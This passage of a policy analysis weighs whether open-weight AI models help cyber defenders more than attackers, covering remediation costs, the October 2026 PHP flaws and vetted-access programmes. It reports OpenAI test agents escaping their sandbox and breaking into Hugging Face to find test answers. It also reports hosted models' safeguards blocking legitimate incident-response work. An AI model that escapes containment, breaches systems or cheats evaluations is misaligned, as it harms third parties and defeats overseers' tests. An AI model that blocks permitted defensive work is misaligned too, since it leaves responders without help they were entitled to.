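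Anthropic published Dario Amodei's reply to the letter within days. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite was at least as likely.

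His example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials. Defence would take years even if it went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that produced Covid-19 vaccines. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) similarly warns that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

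Amodei worries about the biological danger but does not claim to have established it. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to determine how dangerous they are. Both sides also have money at stake, since Anthropic sells closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that other people use to run open ones.

The programmer antirez replied to Amodei that the first serious AI incident will probably happen inside a leading laboratory, while its staff test a new model. This is a good reason not to treat restricted models as safe, but it doesn't show that publishing them would be safer.

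### Whether attackers already have the tool

CrowdStrike and the FBI have found attackers using DeepSeek's published models. Saxe adds that attackers can fine-tune a published model for attacks, which can make it more useful to them than a closed one. Baloo advises security chiefs to assume their adversaries have capable models and to plan for "capability parity".

That is sensible planning, but it overstates what most attackers have today. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, and in July the gap at writing browser attacks was still wide. Bessent's argument for keeping the United States' lead also depends on there being a gap. The first premise is therefore true of published capabilities but mostly unproven for the newest ones, which governments consider restricting.

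Saxe also argues that AI has been good at writing deceptive messages for several years, yet attackers have not transformed their operations with it, which makes the premise less urgent. Threat reports up to July showed attackers using AI mostly to help with existing tactics. The ARTEX campaigns came later and were more automated, so this evidence is dated.

### Whether defence needs the same tool

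Incident response usually does not require the same tools attackers have. When hosted models refused to analyse the July attack on Hugging Face, the company's responders used GLM-5.2, which was not the most capable model available. They needed a model that would do the analysis, and running it themselves also kept the evidence inside the company.

It is less clear whether defenders need the tools attackers have for finding flaws. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) asks whether a stronger model finds every flaw that a weaker one finds. Among human researchers, a less skilled one sometimes notices a flaw that an expert missed.

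*Illustration 13: overlapping searches.* Suppose a program has 100 flaws. An attacker's model finds 40 of them, and a defender's stronger model finds 60. If the defender's model finds every flaw the attacker's does, the defender can repair all 40. If the two models' findings are independent, the defender will find, on average, only 24 of those 40, leaving the attacker 16.

In the second case, the defender should also run the attacker's model. This is easy if the model is public and impossible if it is secret. Withers treats the question as open and recommends that governments measure how much the findings of similar models vary.

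Much defence needs no advanced model, because it means fixing problems that organisations have known how to fix for years. Saxe's own list of what lets attackers into most networks includes exposed administrator pages, missing two-step logins, outdated software and accounts with too many privileges. In 2007 the research organisation MITRE named 13 "unforgivable" software flaws that developers should easily catch, and Withers reports that most still appear on MITRE's list of persistent weaknesses.

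Defenders can also slow attackers down. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives the examples of account lock-outs, limits on data transfers and human approval for risky actions. In its mathematical model, a small improvement in the defender's speed relative to the attacker's lets the defender withstand exponentially more attacks before a breach becomes likely. Delays that apply to all users can provide some of that improvement.

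So the second premise is too strong. Defenders need a permissive model for incident response and probably a variety of good models for finding flaws, but many of their most useful measures don't require the tools attackers have.

### Whether access produces protection

After a model finds a flaw, someone must still confirm it, write and test a repair, and get users to install the repair before anyone is protected. This process is known as remediation. Baloo says that AI-generated reports have overwhelmed the volunteers who maintain open-source software, and that the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, announced a month's break from reviewing them. More access to models could add to the backlog of reports unless the models also help with the repairs.

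Automation is also riskier for defenders than for attackers. An attacker whose tool fails nine times in ten can still benefit from the one success. A single bad patch, installed automatically, may shut down the systems it was meant to protect. Withers cites the disruption caused by CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 as an example. But delaying a patch is dangerous too, because attackers study published patches to find the flaws they fix, then attack whoever hasn't installed them. This once took days or weeks, and the time has been falling.

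Saxe expects defenders to adopt AI faster than attackers because defenders are already losing and have more reason to change. Skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation by traditional methods, so they gain less from new ones. Baloo agrees that defenders should eventually gain more, but thinks attackers have the momentum now because defenders are short of time, people and money.

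They may both be right about different organisations. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) contrasts leading companies, which pay for expensive defences, with "trailing-edge" organisations that don't keep up. It also notes that attackers lack the capacity to exploit all the available flaws. A small firm with poor security may therefore have escaped only because nobody had time to attack it. AI could give attackers that time before the firm has started using AI itself.

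### What happens when both sides invest more

The fourth premise compares the gains to defenders and attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, analysed how this comparison changes as both sides grow stronger. They describe an attacker's expected success as a function

E[S] = F(A, D),

where A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's and S is some measure of success, such as territory captured or systems disrupted. They then keep the ratio of the two investments fixed and raise both. If the attacker's success rises, growth favours offence, and if it falls, growth favours defence.

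In simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growth in both sides' resources first favours offence and then defence. When resources are low, each side covers only part of what the defender has to protect, and extra resources help the attacker reach the gaps. When resources are high, the defender covers nearly everything. For example, a wall along half a border is almost useless against an attacker who can walk around it, so completing the wall more than doubles its value.

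*Illustration 14: better tools for everyone.* Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and that attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with the same probability p, independently of each other. Defenders repair everything they find. The average number left for attackers to use is

100 × p × (1 − p).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of usable flaws | Chance that attackers have at least one |
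|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

If better tools raise the share of flaws that attackers and defenders each find from 10% to 50%, the number of usable flaws nearly triples. Further progress reduces that number. But if an attacker needs only one flaw to get in, they will almost certainly have one until both sides find nearly all of them, so better tools start to help defenders much later.

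Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, mention the security expert Bruce Schneier's view that defenders will eventually be able to find and repair every flaw in a given piece of software. They warn that, until then, the same tools could help attackers most. Withers describes modern software as "dense" with flaws and thinks finding them all is currently impractical, which suggests that defenders are still some way from that point.

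Differential access, which means giving defenders a capability earlier or in fuller form than attackers, could avoid some of the dangerous middle stage. If defenders find 90% of the flaws in Illustration 14 and attackers find 50%, attackers have five usable flaws on average, compared with 25 if both find 50%. Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis therefore supports better tools for defenders more clearly than better tools for everyone.

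Their result also assumes that defenders can afford to cover everything. Withers thinks AI has so far helped defenders on balance, since it can monitor large networks at machine speed and defenders can share what they learn. But rising running costs could reverse this. Once a company has bought an ordinary security program, using it on another thousand computers costs almost nothing. An advanced AI model costs money every time it runs, and it often finds more when it runs longer. The defender's bill therefore grows with the size of the network, while an attacker can pay to examine just one promising part of it.

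At the prices UK AISI estimated for a 100-million-token run, checking 1,000 systems once would cost about $85,000 with Opus and $1,190 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker who examined ten of them would pay about $850 or $12. The defender pays about 100 times as much with either model, but many more defenders could afford the cheaper check. Withers notes that the price of a given level of capability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, while the newest models have stayed expensive. Defenders are therefore at the greatest disadvantage when a capability is new.

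Saxe answers that defenders far outnumber attackers and own far more AI chips. These advantages help when defenders share the work, since one repair to a common program can protect millions of users, but they help much less with a system that only one hospital uses.

Other models cast doubt on any steady trend towards defence. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) compares how much one more unit of AI investment helps each side. In its model, the defender can start with the advantage and lose it as its own investment grows, because some of the attacker's AI works by undermining the defences already in place. The results depend heavily on such assumptions. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that an overall verdict isn't very useful, because "balance" can refer to cost, damage or difficulty, and because policymakers should push it towards defence whichever side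 it favours.

### How long defenders stay exposed

Much of the disagreement comes down to timing. In the simplest case, a new model can find a flaw that nobody could find before. Defenders are exposed from the day attackers get the model until the repair is in place:

exposure = defender access time + remediation time − attacker access time,

or zero if the result is negative. All times run from the day the developer first lets anyone use the model.

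*Illustration 15. Early access and simultaneous release.* Suppose remediation takes six months. If defenders get the model immediately and attackers get an equivalent four months later, exposure is 0 + 6 − 4 = 2 months. If everyone gets the model on the same day, exposure is six months. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Situation | Defender access | Remediation | Attacker access | Exposure |
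|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access for defenders | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 months |
| Simultaneous release | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 months |
| Early access, slow remediation | 0 | 12 | 4 | 8 months |
| Simultaneous release, slow remediation | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 months |
| Early access, fast remediation | 0 | 3 | 4 | None |
| Early access, but the model leaks after a month | 0 | 6 | 1 | 5 months |
| Defender left out until three months after attackers | 7 | 6 | 4 | 9 months |

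Four months of early access shortens exposure by four months whether remediation takes six months or twelve, but that is two-thirds of the exposure in the first case and only a third in the second. As long as some exposure remains, repairing flaws a month sooner reduces it by the same amount as keeping the model from attackers for another month. If remediation takes only three months, the last month of a four-month lead adds nothing.

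A leak removes most of the benefit of giving defenders early access. If an attacker steals the model on the first day, early access protects against that attacker no better than simultaneous release would. It may still help against others, because a spy agency that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret. The benefit therefore has to be calculated separately for each kind of attacker.

The last row shows the situation Baloo fears for smaller organisations. If the early programme excludes a defender, who then gets the model only after attackers have an equivalent, that defender is worse off than under simultaneous release. The defender may still benefit if someone else finds and repairs the flaw.

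Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* uses similar reasoning about the danger of AI systems seizing power, and estimates that closed models lead open ones by about six months. A six-month remediation would then finish just in time. However, the formula includes only duration, and a flaw that a thousand criminals can use for two months may do more harm than one that a single government can use for six.

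Defenders can also limit the damage after an attacker gets in. In the simulations in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the best strategy against cheap attacks relied substantially on ending them quickly. In one case, the chance of a successful attack was 58% whether or not the defender could invest in a faster response, so the benefit came from shorter intrusions.

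### Whom withholding delays

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a fuller model in which nobody knows in advance when each group will get access. If a developer withholds an AI model, skilled adversaries and ordinary defenders both look for substitutes. They might build, steal or distil one, or download a foreign one.

The main variables are:

- λ_S and λ_D, the rates at which skilled adversaries and defenders obtain a substitute, so that the average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D
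- μ, the rate at which selected defenders turn early access into working protection
- the number and variety of defenders a policy reaches
- misuse by opportunists, who would not find a substitute themselves
- the harm that safeguards deter and the legitimate work they obstruct
- the other benefits of access, and losses that nobody can reverse after publication
- ρ, the discount rate, which makes later costs and benefits count for less.

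A group's expected access under restriction, in discounted years, is

λ ÷ (ρ × (λ + ρ)).

Discounted access rises with λ, the rate at which a group finds substitutes. Restriction therefore leaves skilled adversaries with more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster (λ_S > λ_D). With Commey's illustrative rates, adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. At a discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90.

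This is the main condition in the model, but it doesn't settle whether a developer should publish. At the same rates, skilled adversaries have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year and defenders have a 50% chance. Immediate publication raises both to 100%, so defenders gain 50 percentage points and skilled adversaries gain 39. Opportunists, the group whose growth worries supporters of restriction, gain the most, at nearly 100 points.

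The condition can also fail. If defenders usually find a substitute within eight months and adversaries take five years, publication helps adversaries almost four times as much as it helps defenders.

Commey separately considers a hostile state that already has an adequate model, which is close to the situation in the July letter. Withholding another model then doesn't weaken that state at all. Compared with controlled access, publication with safeguards is better when

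extra benefits + harm that defenders prevent − extra misuse > ρ × irreversible loss.

The first three terms are yearly amounts, while the loss happens once. The letter's conclusion therefore depends on how much opportunists would do with the model and how bad the irreversible losses could be. Both might be small for an ordinary coding model, but the loss from a model that could help start a pandemic could outweigh everything on the left.

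A developer can also give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. The head start is useful only if they deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute and before publication. For a window of τ years, the probability of this is

μ ÷ (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

If deployment takes six months on average and adversaries take four to get a substitute, as in Illustration 15, then μ is 2 and λ_S is 3. A one-year window gives defenders about a 40% chance of finishing first. Extending the window hardly helps, because adversaries will usually have a substitute within the year. In Commey's own example of a nearly empty window, deployment takes two years and adversaries need three months, which gives defenders an 11% chance.

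Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with few restrictions. With the illustrative values, early access does best, narrowly ahead of publication with safeguards. But the optimal early-access window is 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum Commey set, and the paper warns against reading it as a recommendation.

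The ranking depends on the values used. Across 2,048 combinations of values, publication with safeguards was best in 43.6%, early access in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publication with few restrictions in 6.8%. Commey chose the ranges without estimating them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities. Narrower ranges reduced controlled access's share to 7.7%, and wider ones raised it to 32.3%.

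Several of the quantities that would decide the question have never been measured. They include how long skilled attackers and different kinds of defenders take to obtain an adequate substitute, how many new attackers publication creates, and how long defenders with access take to deploy protection. Commey recommends that developers who promise defenders a head start tie it to milestones such as tested repairs and protected systems, because a year of early access may produce neither.

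## What happened when cyber defenders had access, and when they did not

In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's internal network. The company's response became the standard example of safeguards hindering a defender.

The intruders were OpenAI's test agents. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that it had been measuring the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. For the test, it had reduced the models' refusals and left out the filters that its public service uses. The agents escaped their isolated test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and began to contain it before it knew where the agents came from.

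### The response at Hugging Face

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and this system flagged the intrusion. Staff then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They needed to put the events in order, identify every password and access key the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

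Hugging Face first sent the log to leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days and sent none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company.

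The time saved is the company's own estimate, based on comparing AI analysis with the usual methods. The company did not compare GLM-5.2 with a closed model, and a closed model that accepted the log might have been just as fast. The gain in confidentiality, however, required running the model in-house, because any outside provider would have received the credentials along with the log.

### How far the case supports open release

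Hugging Face needed a capable model that would process attack material, but not the best one available.

*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that defenders need "the same capabilities" as attackers and that open source is the fastest way to provide them. The first claim goes further than his company's experience supports. The second is more convincing, because nobody needs permission to use a model they have already downloaded, though Delangue's business also depends on open models.

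David Sacks argued there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue. His argument is persuasive for reading logs. But GLM-5.2 also wrote attack code without refusing when CAISI tested it, and Sacks's rule would require American developers to allow that too.

*When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an opinion letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, presents the incident as a reversal of the usual story, in which open models are dangerous and closed ones protect people. Closed models did carry out the attack, and an open one helped with the defence. However, OpenAI had weakened the safeguards for its test, so the attack is not evidence of how well safeguards work in released products.

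Hugging Face's own advice was narrower. It said that before an incident happens, defenders should choose and check a model they can run themselves. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

GLM-5.2 was available at once because it was public, but a developer could instead have licensed a private copy to selected companies. The incident also did not test vetted access, in which a developer checks who a defender is and then relaxes the safeguards. OpenAI runs such a programme but added Hugging Face to it only after the intrusion. The hosted analysis might have worked if Hugging Face had been approved beforehand. But a company can't predict when it will need approval, and a small one may not have the machines to run GLM-5.2 as a fallback.

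### Trials of finding and repairing flaws

Hugging Face used AI to understand an attack that had already happened. The AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA concluded in August 2025, tested whether AI could remove flaws before anyone exploited them. Seven teams reached the final, where their systems had to work without human help. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, and the systems searched 54 million lines of code. Teams earned points for producing an input that triggered a flaw, and more points for repairing the flaw without breaking the program.

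| Type of flaw | Found | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Planted by the organisers | 54 | 43 |
| Real flaws that nobody had planted | 18 | 11 |

Bengio and colleagues attribute the 77%, or 54 planted flaws, to one system, but DARPA's total combines the results of all seven systems. The average cost was about $152 per task, and each task was a body of code to examine rather than a single flaw.

These are good results for systems working alone. But automated checks judged most of the repairs, and a maintainer might reject a patch that passes every test because it makes the program harder to maintain. The $152 also excludes the maintainer's review time. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strongest results for AI in cyber defence still come from controlled or pilot settings.

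Two campaigns on the Firefox browser in 2026 were less controlled but involved real maintainers. In the first, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 searched nearly 6,000 files over two weeks. Anthropic sent 112 reports to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which accepted 22 as genuine vulnerabilities, 14 of them high severity. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) calculates a ratio of about five reports per accepted vulnerability.

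The second campaign used Mythos Preview, the restricted model offered through Anthropic's early-access programme, Project Glasswing. Mozilla credited it with finding 271 of the flaws fixed in Firefox 150, 180 of them high-severity. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws from all sources in April.

This is the clearest case so far of access leading to better protection. Mozilla connected the model to its existing system for testing Firefox automatically with unusual inputs, and to its procedures for removing duplicates, checking patches and preparing releases. A project without these might have received only a long list of suspected flaws. Nobody ran the same campaign with a public model, so it is unclear how much of the result depended on Mythos. Older defences also helped. In the logs, the model kept trying a method of attack that an earlier change to Firefox had blocked.

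### From a report to an installed repair

Remediation usually takes six steps:

1. A maintainer reproduces the flaw and checks whether anyone has already reported it.
2. The maintainer works out how serious it is, including whether an outsider can reach the faulty code and which versions are affected.
3. Someone writes a repair and a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new.
4. Reviewers look for side effects, since other programs may rely on the old behaviour.
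5. The project releases the repair, often after privately warning the companies that distribute its software.
6. Users test the new version and install it.

Pesoli and colleagues use the word "bugonomics" for the economics of this work. They divide the total cost into five parts:

C_total = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T

C_G is the cost of generating possible findings, C_V is the cost of validating them and removing duplicates, and C_I is the cost of establishing their impact. C_R is the cost of preparing the patch, tests and explanation, and C_T is the cost of prioritising, reviewing and releasing the repair. These terms exclude the users' costs in step 6.

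If a campaign produces N reports and a share π of them are genuine, the cost of each accepted repair is

(C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) ÷ (N × π),

plus any spending on C_I. AI has made C_G much cheaper. It can also help with the other parts, by writing test cases and draft patches for example, but experts still have to check the results.

*Illustration 16: what free searching would save.* Take the 112 reports and 22 genuine flaws of the first Firefox campaign, and suppose that the search cost $10,000 and an expert's time costs $150 an hour. Each report takes an hour to check. Each genuine flaw takes ten hours to prepare a repair for and five to review and release. The total is

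$10,000 + $16,800 + $33,000 + $16,500 = $76,300,

or about $3,470 per repair. If the search were free, each repair would still cost about $3,010, only 13% less.

The work also falls to different people. The finder does the search, while maintainers do most of what follows, often unpaid on evenings and weekends. Rejecting a plausible but false report can take them as long as confirming a true one.

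*Illustration 17: How more reports can lead to fewer repairs.* Suppose a project has 40 hours a week for security work and checks every report before repairing anything. Each report takes an hour to check, and one in five identifies a genuine flaw, which takes ten hours to repair.

| Reports per week | Hours left for repairs | Genuine flaws | Repaired | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
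| 20 | 20 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 40 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

At 40 reports a week, the project does nothing but check reports. A real team would start skipping some and might ignore a serious one. If the finders included a reliable demonstration of each flaw and a tested patch, so that each check took 15 minutes and each repair took three hours, the project could handle all 40 reports in 34 hours.

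Pesoli and colleagues recommend that companies which depend on open-source software do this preparatory work themselves before reporting a flaw. They would judge a campaign by accepted repairs per hour of maintainers' time. That figure is not available for the Firefox campaigns because neither Anthropic nor Mozilla has published the hours involved. The public record probably also makes such work look easier than it is, since organisations have little reason to publicise a campaign that wasted maintainers' time.

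### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Security practitioners and forum users called October 2026 "Black October" because so many serious flaws and attacks became public within a few days. The flaws that caused the most alarm were in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites whose server language is known. Two of these flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could be combined to let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in.

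Defenders found these flaws with the help of closed models. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline* reports that researchers at two security companies, Calif and Wiz, identified them in mid-August. Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz used the same model along with Wiz's own AI agent and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Sundararajan, in *Black October*, adds that people had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible, but no one had managed to build one.

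The PHP Foundation planned to publish the repairs on 22 October, but details leaked on online forums, and Calif accidentally posted a video of a working attack on 20 October. The foundation released the repairs a day early, about two months after the discovery. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* says a team led by OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative developed them, although Sundararajan notes that volunteers did much of the patching.

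Installing the repairs went worse. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) cites the internet-scanning company Censys, which found that nearly a week after the release, about 11.2 million PHP services ran a repaired version and 32.5 million still ran a vulnerable one. Another 60 million or more did not show their version. Owners updated about 4.3 million services on each of the first two days, then the pace fell sharply. The most common version was PHP 7.4, which had received its last update four years earlier.

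The count is imprecise because some distributors repair a program without changing its version number, but it shows that most of the exposure came from server owners who had not installed an update in years. Defenders had known about the flaws for two months before the repair was ready, and a better model for finding flaws would not have made these owners install it.

### Attempts, breaches and precautions

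Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to use the PHP flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and eventually millions. Amazon had recorded attempts on 17 October against decoy servers it runs to attract attackers. It is not known how those attackers learned of the flaws.

Exploit attempts can fail, however. The News International's *PHP security vulnerability triggers millions of exploit attempts, Cloudflare warns* also reports that Amazon believed at the time that nobody was exploiting the flaws widely. The attack was hard to carry out, partly because servers place programs at unpredictable locations in memory. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that attackers had used PHP2Shell to breach a European government, then withdrew the claim because they couldn't confirm how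 the attackers had got in.

The first reported breaches came later that month. According to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026), the security company Dream found that Chinese attackers had taken over 25 servers, some belonging to organisations linked to the US government. The account comes from one company and describes attacks on firewalls that ran outdated software and had a management page exposed to the internet, two of the common weaknesses that Saxe lists.

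More victims may emerge, because confirmed breaches usually come to light weeks or months later, as Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, points out in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*. Some disruption was immediate and did not result from a successful attack, because governments in Europe and Australia took websites offline as a precaution.

The month's other disclosures also ranged from theoretical danger to actual loss.

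| Event | What people disclosed | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's monthly update | More than 1,400 repaired flaws | Attackers were already using one of them |
| eMudhra certificates | Guessable secret keys that could be used to impersonate websites | No false certificates in the public logs |
| GitLab | A flaw of the highest severity, with a repair | None in Sundararajan's account |
| LiteLLM | A compromised version of a tool for connecting to AI models | A real compromise, which the project contained within hours |
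| Binance | A theft from the cryptocurrency exchange | US$6 billion stolen |

Microsoft's total was far above September's record of nearly 1,000, which was about ten times the normal number. Microsoft credits AI for the increase. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the company had disclosed more than 4,000 flaws by October, while only 26 Microsoft flaws had been added to the US government's list of exploited ones that year. Administrators can install the fixes for those 26 first, but they can't tell which of the others attackers will use next.

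Pesoli and colleagues cite figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that, by the end of 2025, attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws disclosed that year. But attackers often act quickly when they do exploit a flaw. Of the 884 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in 2025, attackers had exploited 29% on or before the day the flaw was published.

AI may also make it cheaper to turn a flaw into an attack. In Anthropic's early tests on Firefox, several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two crude attacks, which worked only with some of the browser's protections removed. In October, researchers at Claroty used AI to build working attacks on supermarket refrigeration systems in 28 minutes for about $6. A refrigerator controller is probably much easier to attack than a browser, so the two results can't show how fast the cost is falling.

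### Whether attacks increased

The best evidence of wider harm comes from companies that investigate breaches. Reuters surveyed 16 cyber response, technology and insurance firms, and most reported large increases in October, many between 30% and 100%. The head of the Israeli company Sygnia recalls turning away as many victims on 29 October as in the first half of the year. Both findings appear in The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026).

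Not every company saw a surge. Sophos and Huntress recorded about as many incidents as in October 2025. Rapid7 recorded 41% more, but the number of severe ones stayed the same. The companies counted different things, such as calls from customers, incidents and critical cases, so an average would mean little. They also could gain from public alarm because they sell help with breaches, which makes the three less dramatic reports more credible.

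The survey is evidence that many defenders were busier in October. It doesn't establish how many of the extra incidents involved AI, or link them to the flaws disclosed that month. Stolen passwords and old, unpatched flaws could account for many of them. The survey also shows another shortage of human labour, since victims could not find anyone to investigate. Faster analysis of the kind Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 could help if more responders had suitable models.

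The Center for AI Safety quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that he no longer expects people to be able to "just patch all the bugs" and that the whole model of defence will have to change. The slow installation of the PHP repairs supports his first point, though his company sells cyber defence tools.

### Lambert's reassessment of open models

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, was less worried. A few weeks before the PHP disclosure, he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. He pointed to GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable. More than a month after Z.ai published its weights, he saw little public sign that much had changed. He thought an open Mythos would have accelerated existing trends in cyberattacks without creating a new level of danger.

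On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this but said he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was a poor word for a period when the software industry would have to change how it works, at great expense. He also gave more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted instability but not collapse. He still thought some warnings had gone too far, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin's statement in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states.

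Lambert remains calm mainly because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox. An attacker would still have had to put such a page online and get people to visit it. This is an obstacle, but criminals already know how to attract visitors to malicious pages, so it may delay them less than a difficult technical step would.

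The events of October are also weak evidence about how dangerous open models are. Closed models found the PHP flaws, and Claude apparently helped find many of the flaws in Microsoft's update, so most of the surge in disclosures would probably have happened even if no open models had been released. The attacks that used ARTEX with DeepSeek's models are more direct evidence of danger from open models, although the attackers may have used a hosted service.

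Another problem with treating GLM-5.3 as a stand-in for Mythos is that selected defenders had been using Mythos for months by the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Mozilla alone had already fixed the 271 flaws that Mythos found in Firefox. If Anthropic had published Mythos in April, attackers could have used it to search for those flaws before they were fixed. The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release might mean that open models of this kind are less dangerous than people feared, or that the defenders' head start had worked.

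## Programmes that give defenders access first

The head start that Mozilla and others had with Mythos is an example of differential access. *Asymmetry by Design*, a report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes three ways a developer can provide it.

Under Promote Access, the developer releases a lower-risk capability openly and encourages important defenders to use it. Under Manage Access, it controls who gets a medium-risk capability and gives some defenders priority. Under Deny by Default, it limits the most dangerous capabilities to a few chosen defenders. Some defenders should have access at every level of risk.

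To choose among the three, a developer first assesses how the model could help attackers and defenders, and sets a specific goal, such as letting researchers find flaws early. It then rates possible defenders. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* says this rating should cover how securely a defender could use the model and how much depends on that defender. These criteria can conflict. For example, a water utility may be vital but too poorly protected to be trusted with a dangerous model. A better-protected supplier could then use the model on its behalf.

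### Applying for access

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on the code of most partners could affect more than 100 million people. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

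Glasswing was close to Deny by Default. In October, Anthropic opened Mythos-class models to many more defenders through its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Red Team Access adds writing attack code and breaking into systems with the owner's permission. Specialized Access adds tests of critical systems such as power grids, and Glasswing members move into this tier. Every tier includes the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but the safeguards differ.

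Suppose that a small firm that tests other companies' security applies for Red Team Access. An administrator gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number, proves their own identity with a photo ID, and describes the firm's work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the further evidence for a small firm without an industry accreditation or similar credential:

- a business registration at least a year old
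- public information about its services
- at least two testers with recognised certificates
- a recent contract, test report or client reference, with confidential details removed.

The firm must also declare that it has protections including background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand is causing delays. In the meantime, the firm can use Defense Access if it qualifies.

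After approval, the firm can give access to up to 75 people from the team named in its application. If it exceeds the limit, all of its workspaces lose access until it removes someone. The model will help with authorised attacks, but Anthropic still prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage, among other things. Anthropic normally keeps data from the firm's use to check for misuse, and people may review requests that its automated systems flag.

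This approval covers only the firm's own systems. The firm needs a second approval to test a client's network, and the client may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion.

Most of these checks show that the firm exists and is competent in its field. They are weaker evidence of how its staff will behave, so the programme also depends on monitoring.

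### How OpenAI's programme compares

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began as a limited pilot. In April 2026 it expanded to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, TestingCatalog reported. It is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products, and has two tiers: Daybreak Blue for defensive work, and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks and advanced research.

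| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Defense Access, with a paid plan | Daybreak Blue, with a paid plan and a physical security key |
| Organisations | All three tiers | Blue or Red |
| Models | The same recent models in every tier | Blue relaxes safeguards on some general models; Red adds newer ones and specialised cyber models |
| Most restricted access | Specialized Access, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | GPT-6 Cyber, which needs separate approval on top of Red |
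| Data | Anthropic keeps it, with some exemptions | Approval doesn't include zero data retention, which customers must arrange separately |
| Work for customers | Separate approval for each service or product | Separate partner programme |

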